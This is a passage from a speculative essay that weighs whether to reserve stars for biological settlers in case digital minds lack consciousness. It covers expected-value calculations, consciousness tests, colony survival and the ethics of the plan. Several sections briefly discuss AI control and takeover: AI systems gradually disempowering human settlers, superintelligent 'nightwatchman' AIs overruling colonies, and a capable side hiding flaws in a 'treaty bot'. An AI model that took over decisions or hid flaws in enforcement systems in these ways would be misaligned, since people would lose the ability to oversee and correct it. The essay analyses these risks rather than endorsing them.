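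That fraction would probably be tiny. Suppose researchers take 10,000 years to find the answer and the news takes another 100,000 to cross the galaxy. Over a future of 2.5 billion years, *f* is less than 0.005%.

Most of the expected loss from waiting comes from the case where digital minds are conscious and each bit of starlight could support ten thousand times as much life. Storage loses time only if the digital settlers feel nothing and someone discovers this. With these values of *p*, *q* and *R*, losing a year therefore reduces expected value about 180,000 times as much under waiting as under storage.

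This advantage depends on the settlers actually handing over their stars. If they do so with probability *h*, the gain from storage falls to about 0.05*h*. Using Ord's rate of loss, storage then beats waiting only if *h* is high enough:

| Time until an answer | Expected cost of waiting | Storage is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00018 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0018 | 96% |
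| 10,000 years | 0.018 | 64% |
| 28,000 years | 0.05 | 0% |

If an answer is likely within a few centuries, a short wait loses so little value that carrying biology in storage is better only if the handover is almost certain. Under linear value, though, the choice affects only 0.05 units of value out of a total of 9,000.

Living settlers lower the expected value much more than stored biology does. Reserving 1% of the galaxy for them lowers it by about 90, as much as delaying everyone by 50 million years. The loss would fall by roughly half if research had an even chance of soon settling whether digital minds are conscious, and the settlers promised to give up their stars if they are. But then biological people would be the ones somebody had to persuade to upload or leave.

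### When extra lives count for less

Diminishing returns make an answer far more valuable. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of resources, and the Solar System stays biological whatever happens and has a hundred-billionth of the galaxy's resources. If the only alternative were an all-digital fleet, the planner would give up to 74% of the galaxy's resources for a 50% chance of getting an answer. By Ord's estimates, it would take several billion years for that fraction of the reachable galaxies to move out of reach.

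But a planner with logarithmic value does better by reserving 10% of the galaxy for biological settlers now. This gains about 1.7 times as much as an immediate 50% chance of an answer, because the reserve helps whether or not anyone ever learns if digital minds are conscious. With the reserve in place, an answer would only let the planner improve the split, so the largest loss worth accepting for one falls from 74% to 15%. If value has a low ceiling, a thousand biological colonies provide nearly all the protection that an answer could.

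Bostrom argued that delay would lose a great deal of value even if part of what matters, such as diversity, grew more slowly as the population increased, provided that another significant part kept growing with the number of happy lives. For someone with such mixed values, the loss from a long delay depends mainly on the part that keeps growing.

### Tests that replace part of a brain

The value *q* = 0.5 assumes a great deal about research. With *R* = 10⁴, a planner with linear value changes the plan only if *p* drops below 1 in 10,000. If that planner starts at 90%, the evidence would have to shift the odds by a factor of about 90,000. Weaker evidence would not change the plan, so it would have no value for this decision. A planner with logarithmic value could use weaker evidence, because the best biological share rises steadily as *p* falls.

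The most direct experiment proposed so far is the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a procedure in which surgeons temporarily suppress activity in one region of a person's brain and have a silicon chip perform that region's function. The person then introspects. If the relevant kind of experience is still there, such as the sight of colors, Schneider concludes that the chip can support consciousness. If it is missing, the result is inconclusive, because the surgeons may have wired a good chip badly.

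Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". The people who want such a test suspect that a machine could behave as if it were conscious without having the right internal structure. They should have the same suspicion about a report from a brain running partly on chips, and most people who would trust that report didn't need the test.

How serious this is depends on how closely the chip matches the tissue it replaces. If the chip sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, the person will say the same things whether or not any experience has been lost, as in Chalmers's replacement argument. Passing the test would then give no evidence that experience remains, and failing it would show only that the chip was not an exact match.

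A chip that did a region's job in a different way could tell researchers more. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can often point to objects that they say they cannot see. If patients with a visual chip could catch a ball but insisted that they saw nothing, the chip would be processing visual information without producing the experience, or at least without the patient noticing it. If the chip replaced only a small region, that judgment would come from a mostly biological brain, but it would depend more on the silicon being tested as surgeons replaced more of the brain.

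Suppose such a chip fails 10% of the time if silicon can support experience and 40% of the time if it cannot. One failure would lower *p* from 90% to 69%, and bringing *p* below 1 in 10,000 would take nine independent failures. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, Schneider imagines a patient who goes back year after year to try the designers' newest chips. Repeated failures would be some evidence that silicon cannot support experience, but they would not be independent if the designers kept making the same mistake.

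Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner also proposed a test for an AI with no biological parts. As in Block's test, engineers would keep it from learning how people talk about consciousness. They would then ask, for instance, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program, or ask it to discuss two people swapping bodies. An AI that handled such ideas easily might be drawing on its own experience. The examiners would have to teach it enough words to understand the questions without teaching it enough to fake the answers. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that this may be possible but raise the audience problem again, since someone who worries about internal structure can always look for an explanation of the answers that doesn't involve experience.

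The Chip Test needs someone whose consciousness is not in doubt, and Schneider notes that it "actually involves humans". A fully uploaded civilization could still simulate the operation, but whether the simulated patient was conscious beforehand would be as uncertain as the result. The civilization could grow new subjects from stored genomes, though that would take a couple of decades and mean raising children partly for an experiment on their brains. Keeping a biological population at home would be simpler. A few million people would use almost none of the galaxy's resources and would raise *q* for everyone else.

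Schwitzgebel doubts that an answer will come soon. In *AI and Consciousness*, he lists ten features that consciousness might require, such as unity, self-awareness and availability to the rest of the mind, and argues that neither introspection nor analysis of concepts can show which of them it needs. He predicts that engineers will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious machines before anybody knows. This is a strong reason to expect a low *q* over the next few decades, but a much weaker one over a thousand years of research. A civilization that can wait 28,000 years has time to try and reject many theories.

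### Who claims the stars first

The calculation of *d* counted only natural losses during a delay, but losses to rivals could be far larger. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. First-come, first-served allocation would give the stars to the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would give them to the richest. Owners could trade or give away stars afterward, but the first allocation would still shape what happened later.

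The race could be quick. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Someone might even gain control before any starship left. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggested that whoever first began surrounding the Sun with energy collectors would have a good chance of dominating everyone else, unless advanced AI had already decided the outcome.

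A planner who waits alone may therefore lose the galaxy to someone else. If waiting carries a 1% chance that a rival claims every star and creates nothing of value, the expected loss is 1,800 times the break-even level. If the rival would send much the same digital settlers, the planner loses less, but waiting achieves nothing, since those settlers would be just as likely to lack experience. Waiting works only if nearly everyone able to launch waits. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that serious delays can require more international agreement than is feasible, and that a rush of ungoverned settlement would make it harder to agree on a period of reflection.

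MacAskill suggests some smaller steps, such as new space laws that make any claim outside the Solar System conditional on international agreement, an idea he credits to Ord. He also suggests treaties that expire unless the parties renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computing. If digital settlers held their stars on such terms, the parties could review the evidence on consciousness at each renewal. MacAskill warns that the parties might use a lot of resources competing for influence before each renewal. Another risk is what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a group secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for 20, and then for 40. Settlers with a temporary claim could extend their hold on a star in this way.

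### Asking settlers to give up their stars

Another difficulty with storage is that digital settlers without conscious experience would probably still believe they had it, or act exactly as if they did. If researchers at home concluded that the settlers felt nothing and sent a message saying they should make way for biological people, conscious settlers would be very unlikely to give up their worlds. Unconscious settlers who function the same way would also refuse, with the same arguments and apparent indignation.

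Their refusal might be reasonable even by the planner's own standard. If the research had lowered *p* to 1%, an all-digital galaxy would still have 100 times the expected value of a biological one. Settlers who cared only about the total amount of good life should keep refusing until the evidence was overwhelming.

Planners could make the request easier to accept. Biological people could take over gradually, as hardware wore out. The digital settlers could be stored instead of deleted, so that later generations could restart them if the theory turned out to be wrong. Engineers might also design digital settlers who wanted to hand over when the message came and wanted to keep that desire. But if the digital settlers were conscious, anyone who forged the message could then remove them from an entire galaxy.

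The alternative is enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to overrule the colony it helps found. The AI would stop a short list of galactic crimes, such as seizing other people's stars or creating suffering on a vast scale, and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. Legitimate authorities at home could send it new rules.

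A nightwatchman could in principle enforce a handover, but the proposal does not discuss unconscious settlers. One of the nightwatchman's main duties is to protect property, so it would defend the settlers against the biological newcomers unless the settlers' title to their stars was conditional from the start. A handover is also a much larger power than the narrow remit Forethought has in mind. According to the essay, the plan is probably not worth adopting if nobody can guarantee that the machines will stick to such a remit. Other concerns raised in the essay apply here too, including that a flaw shared by identical nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once.

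Distance weakens any control from home. Within the Milky Way, a reply could take up to 200,000 years. Ord shows that a craft more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never get a signal home, and about seven-eighths of the affectable universe's volume lies beyond that halfway mark. People at home could send instructions to many of the galaxies there but would never learn whether anyone had followed them.

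Planners can avoid evicting anyone by letting digital settlers take most of the galaxy at once and keeping the other star systems empty, with stored genomes nearby, for whoever turns out to be conscious. Under linear value, holding back 1% of the stars brings 1% of the gain and 1% of the loss of holding back all of them, so it stops being worthwhile after the same 28,000 years at Ord's rate. If value has a low ceiling, a few thousand empty systems would secure most of the benefit of learning whether digital minds are conscious. The nightwatchmen would have to keep everyone out of the empty systems, which is closer to the job Forethought designed them for.

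## How the hedge could fail or do harm

The biological share protects against an empty galaxy only if biological people keep it. Let *s* be the probability that they do. If digital minds are not conscious, a share *x* then yields *sx* on average instead of *x*. The hedge still gives up the same number of digital lives, unless digital settlers later take over the abandoned stars. *s* is probably similar whether or not digital minds are conscious, because digital neighbors would behave the same way in either case.

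In new calculations, the effect of a low *s* depends on the planner's rule. Under linear value, biological settlers have the higher expected value only if *p* is below *s*/*R*. At *R* = 10⁴, lowering *s* from 100% to 50% moves that threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. With logarithmic value and *p* = 0.9, the best biological share is 10% if *s* is 100%, about 5% if *s* is 50%, and about 1% if *s* is 10%.

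If value has a low ceiling, survival matters far more than the number of star systems settled. If digital minds are not conscious and nobody is left at home, then under the illustrative ceiling used earlier, raising *s* from 50% to 60% adds more than a thousand times as much value as expanding from a thousand biological star systems to most of the galaxy.

Even rare disasters add up over billions of years. If the settlers had a 1% chance of dying out in each million years, they would last about 100 million years on average. That is 4% of the 2.5-billion-year future that Newberry estimated, so under linear value *s* would be about 4%.

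### How biological settlers could disappear

A small colony could die out through inbreeding or bad luck. In a 500-year simulation with *HERITAGE* (2017), a program that models crews on interstellar ships, a crew of the size Moore proposed died out around year 470 on average. But moderately larger groups are much safer from inbreeding. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, which models the extinction of the Neanderthals, tested starting populations from 50 to 5,000. With realistic estimates of the harm from inbreeding, only the populations of 50 were at risk in nearly all the scenarios.

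Chance also affects births. Some women have no children, and sometimes a whole generation is of one sex. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, calculated that a family line needs about 2.7 children per woman to avoid extinction, rather than the usual replacement figure of 2.1. At 2.1, 94 of 100 simulated lines died out within 20 generations, and the other six kept growing.

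A colony would start with many couples, which makes this danger much smaller. If each couple's line independently had a 94% chance of ending, all the lines would end about 5% of the time with 50 founding couples and almost never with 500.

Low fertility, however, can end a population of any size. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is at least a quarter smaller than the last, so a billion people would shrink to about a hundred in 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. Cuaresma and colleagues give current rates of 1.29 for Italy and 0.87 for South Korea. Settlers with similar rates could die out without any disaster, unless machines kept growing new people from stored genomes.

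A settlement that relies on machines could fail if it has too few people to do the work survival requires. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compares the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers could supply. Larger groups need less work per person because they can share buildings, equipment and specialists, and Salotti roughly estimates that at least 110 people would be needed. Salotti also warns that a small society could collapse through lost know-how, deadly fights or poor organization.

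Salotti estimates that vehicles, computers and robots usually last around ten years. If the machines stopped maintaining a colony, its people might therefore have only about a decade to learn to replace them. A colony of a billion people who had always relied on machines for food and housing could be in more danger than a colony of 110 engineers.

Settlers could also keep their machines but lose control of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which human labor earns almost nothing, while people stay rich through investments or public payments. AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until nearly all economic activity serves AI operations. Settlers who stayed rich in this way might not notice that they had lost the power to defend their stars.

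*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios that combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. In one account it discusses, AI systems end up running society without people ever challenging them. Settlers sent to preserve biological life would have a clear reason to challenge such systems, but they would have to keep doing so for millions of years, beside neighbors who could grow much faster.

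Bostrom and Shulman think a society with access to resources in space could quickly grow far larger than one without it. They consider a race to grow more likely than an immediate attack, because a society that became overwhelmingly dominant could coerce the others with little effort.

### Many colonies with a shared weakness

Sending several colonies seems an obvious precaution. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) compares one big colony with many small ones in a mathematical model where collapses strike at random and kill some of a colony's members. With *n* colonies there are *n* times as many collapses but also *n* chances of survival. In the model, the extra chances outweigh the extra collapses, so a population divided among many colonies can survive in harsher conditions than a single colony can.

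That model assumes that colonies collapse independently. The table below shows how much this assumption matters when each colony has a 50% chance of surviving. In the right-hand column, a single cause has a 40% chance of destroying every colony. If that does not happen, each colony has a five in six chance of surviving, so any one colony's overall chance is still 50%.

| Number of colonies | Chance that at least one survives if failures are independent | Chance with a shared cause |
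|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 60% |

For a planner who mainly wants some conscious people to survive, *s* is the figure that matters in the table. After the first few colonies, that planner gains almost nothing from sending more and should work on the shared cause of failure instead. A planner who values colonies in proportion to how many survive would find the two columns equally good, because on average half the colonies survive in both. The difference between the columns would matter to that planner too if survivors could resettle the empty stars.

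The colonies would share many of the most likely dangers. They might all receive the same attractive offer to upload, depend on the same machine design, or face the same digital majority. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that separating settlements protects them only against certain dangers, and only if each has its own reserves and can renew what it uses.

A colony also gives no protection until it can survive alone. In an example from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a catastrophe at home has a 1% chance of happening within a century. A settlement with a 90% chance of surviving it would cut the risk of total loss by 0.9 percentage points if it were independent from the start, but by only 0.63 points if independence took 30 years.

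Independence also creates a risk of war. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns that settlers who stopped communicating could drift apart from the home civilization in ideology and technology and eventually fight it. Since this risk grows with each split, it concludes that a civilization leaving its star would have reason to move all at once. Moving all at once would defeat the purpose of the hedge. Colonies could instead stay in contact and trade ideas while keeping separate food, energy and repair systems, but a persuasive idea could still spread to all of them.

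### Staying safe among a digital majority

Biological settlers would probably be a tiny minority. At *R* = 10⁴, a galaxy with a 10% biological share would have about 90,000 digital residents for every biological one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would let such a majority control property law and public spending. Even equal treatment, such as giving everybody the same basic income, could be fatal to the settlers. If digital minds kept multiplying, the payment would fall toward what a digital mind needs to live on, which is too little for a human.

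The speed of digital society adds to the danger. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose, for illustration, that digital society runs a thousand times faster than human society and has one such upheaval per century of its own time. A human who lives for 80 years would see 800 of them. To have an even chance of keeping a home for life, that person would need about a 99.9% chance of keeping it through each one.

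Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live very well and want to protect the human share. These minds would design later generations to protect it too. Bostrom and Shulman describe a related tool, the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. Exact copies could protect minority rights for as long as the hardware lasted, but the same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

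Both sides would have to trust the bot. They could build it together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, but this works only if the less capable side can build one that is good enough. Biological settlers would probably be the less capable side, and the gap would widen as digital minds improved. The settlers would do best to agree on the terms before departure, while they could still understand the machines.

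### Designing minds to agree

If engineers design a digital majority to protect biological people, that majority may seem to have been cheated. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with genetically engineering human eggs and sperm to give children specific dispositions. Parents already teach children to respect customs and institutions, but a child can object to what they are taught. Fixing a preference before birth bypasses the child's mind and will, and some people would find that wrong even if it were safe and the child were happy.

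Shulman and Bostrom give two replies, without claiming to settle the matter:

- **There may be no neutral default.** Human parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some goals. They might as well choose goals with good consequences.
- **The mind need not be divided against itself.** An engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the imposed one, and suffer from guilt or frustration. Engineers might avoid this in a digital mind by making it more unified, or by adding only a mild preference that leaves it free to pursue its other interests.

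The replies are more convincing for a small reserve than for servitude. Bostrom and Shulman accept that giving AIs specific motivations is not generally wrong, but they do not think engineered consent is a reliable safeguard. A mind eager to serve could copy itself into a huge exploited class. Planners should therefore ask whether the arrangement would be fair to digital citizens who had not been designed to like it. Leaving one star in ten thousand to others might pass that test, but working without pay for biological landlords would not.

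The objection also assumes that the digital minds are conscious, or matter morally for some other reason. If they are not conscious, and only conscious beings can be wronged, then designing their preferences wrongs nobody.

### People who never chose to go

Biological settlers could be wronged whether or not digital minds are conscious. Most passengers on a world ship would be born and die on board. Schwartz (2018) argues in *Worldship Ethics* that such voyages risk wrongfully exploiting these people, and that nobody should start one unless those born on board will have freedom in education, work and reproduction.

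Those freedoms conflict with the smallest crews. Marin's estimate of 98 founders, from *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), depends partly on a mating scheme that does not pair each woman with a single man, and real people might not follow it. A colony of only 110 settlers could also hardly let everyone choose their own job if it needed a doctor or a metalworker.

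One reply is that nobody chooses to be born, and that these particular people would not otherwise have existed. On this view, creating them harms them only if their lives are not worth living. *Human Enhancement*, which discusses birth and death on a starship, cites several authors who think we can tell whether a life is above or below the "zero point" at which it becomes worth living. But Schwartz's objection is about exploitation, and a person can be exploited and still be glad to be alive.

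The settlers' lives need not be hard or cramped. Machines could build habitats at the destination and then grow people there, so nobody would have to be born on a ship, and a star system has room for large and varied societies. But the first generation of children, raised by machines, would still be part of an experiment they had not agreed to.

Settlers should also be free to leave, which for many would mean uploading. Allowing uploading lowers *s*, but forbidding it would hold people captive to maintain a hedge for others. Higher birth rates could offset a moderate loss. If a tenth of each generation uploaded before having children, the remaining women would need about 2.3 children each, instead of 2.1, to keep the population steady.

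### Taking animals and ecosystems

Biological people need plants and microbes, and they might want forests and wildlife too. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes an environmental case for taking them. Owe values Earth's living system as a whole for its own sake, not only for its use to humans, and rejects the idea that people could thrive detached from the rest of nature. Owe's ideal future would contain many different Earth-like worlds, on transformed planets or in built habitats. Owe accepts that keeping suffering low in these worlds would be a challenge.

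Most wild animals die young, often from hunger, disease or predators. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, the futurist Sandberg warns that life seeded on a dead planet might evolve into a "suffering machine". In the underlying paper, *To seed or not to seed* (2025), Sandberg and Soryl agree that humanity should wait before sending microbes to other planets, although one leans toward valuing life itself and the other toward valuing how creatures feel.

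*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues against creating wild ecosystems and answers three defenses of doing so:

- **Opposing new wildlife implies destroying existing wildlife.** The paper replies that people can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans.
- **Wild animals feel more pleasure than suffering.** The evidence is weak, and a slight surplus of pleasure might not justify the worst agonies. Evolution also tends to favor pain because it teaches animals to avoid danger.
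- **Ecosystems have value of their own.** Even if they do, the animals would bear the suffering for the sake of something that does not benefit them.

The paper adds that a civilization can still seed a planet later if it waits, but probably cannot undo the seeding. *Positive wild animal welfare* (2023) disputes the pessimistic view of wild animals' lives, arguing that intuitions can go either way without better ways to measure welfare in the wild. That uncertainty supports caution, since a mistake could last for billions of years.

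This harm matters most if digital minds are not conscious, which is the case the hedge is meant to cover. The settlers and their animals would then be the only conscious beings among the stars, and the animals could greatly outnumber the people. If the animals' suffering outweighed the people's happiness, the hedge would do more harm than good, and a higher *s* would make things worse.

Settlers could live without wilderness, in built habitats with crops, gardens and carefully chosen microbes. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* accepts that a biosphere could in principle support humans while involving fewer painful early deaths than Earth's does. A commenter on *wild animal welfare in the far future*, an online discussion, suggested that AI and tiny robots might one day monitor and manage nature almost everywhere. Owe would probably find a galaxy of farms and gardens impoverished,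 but its inhabitants could add wildlife later if they learned how to give animals good lives.

### Equal status for digital minds

If digital minds are conscious, reserving stars for biological people might treat digital people as second class. Shulman and Bostrom propose a *principle of substrate non-discrimination*, which holds that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They warn that people once used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. The objection is strongest for emulations, which may differ from biological settlers in little except their hardware.

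A planner can fully accept this principle and still hedge, because it applies to beings with the same conscious experience, and the planner does not know whether digital settlers have any. The reserve exists because of that doubt and does not imply that a conscious digital life is worth less than a biological one.

Equal status also does not require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of doctors who save a younger patient before an older one because the younger will benefit more. People may keep promises to some and not others, or favor their own children, without thinking other people matter less.

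Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule by asking whether we would accept it among biological people in a similar position. They imagine humans who can pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Most societies would limit how many babies people made this way, if only to keep their welfare systems solvent. It would also seem fair to set aside some land for people who had children in the ordinary way, especially if nobody lived there yet.

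A reserve could still become unjust. Evicting digital residents to create it, or denying them votes and legal protection elsewhere, would go far beyond what insurance requires. If researchers proved that digital minds were conscious, the original reason for the reserve would disappear. Biological people might then keep their homes because of a promise or as a protected minority, but they would have a weak claim to millions of empty stars.

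### When an empty galaxy is no loss

For a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, a galaxy of unconscious machines is as good as an empty one. Adding biological settlers could only make it worse, because they might suffer.

Yet a negative utilitarian might support a large biological share if somebody is going to settle the galaxy anyway. Suppose every conscious life, biological or digital, contains the same amount of suffering. At *p* = 0.9 and *R* = 10⁴, each biological settler takes the place of digital settlers with 9,000 times as much expected suffering. The same formula that leads a planner who values happiness to send only digital settlers would lead a negative utilitarian to send only biological ones, although a negative utilitarian would prefer to leave the reserved stars empty.

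Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. It still advises compromise, because people who want to reduce suffering have little chance of stopping settlement. They could accept settlement in return for safeguards, such as limits on spreading wildlife and on simulating creatures in pain.

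Center on Long-Term Risk also considers whether humans should settle space to stop aliens from doing so. If human settlement would cause half as much suffering as alien settlement, going first reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. Settlers who felt nothing would cause no suffering, so by the same reasoning sending them would reduce expected suffering if there were any chance of aliens coming. A negative utilitarian might therefore prefer settlers who feel nothing, which is the outcome the hedge is meant to guard against.

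*Person-affecting* views hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, nobody has a duty to fill the galaxy, so it is no loss if conscious settlers never exist. It is also no loss if a biological reserve prevents digital lives, so the hedge has no benefit and most of its downside disappears too.

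Few people accept the strict version, because it also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives extra weight to existing people but still counts future ones. Asymmetric versions hold that we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no matching duty to create happy ones, so they would count the risk of unhappy settlers against the hedge and give no credit for happy ones.

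Even on a strict person-affecting view, it would be a terrible loss if people alive today uploaded expecting to go on experiencing life and in fact experienced nothing. A planner with this view would have good reason to discourage uploading until the evidence improved, but no reason to send biological settlers to other stars.
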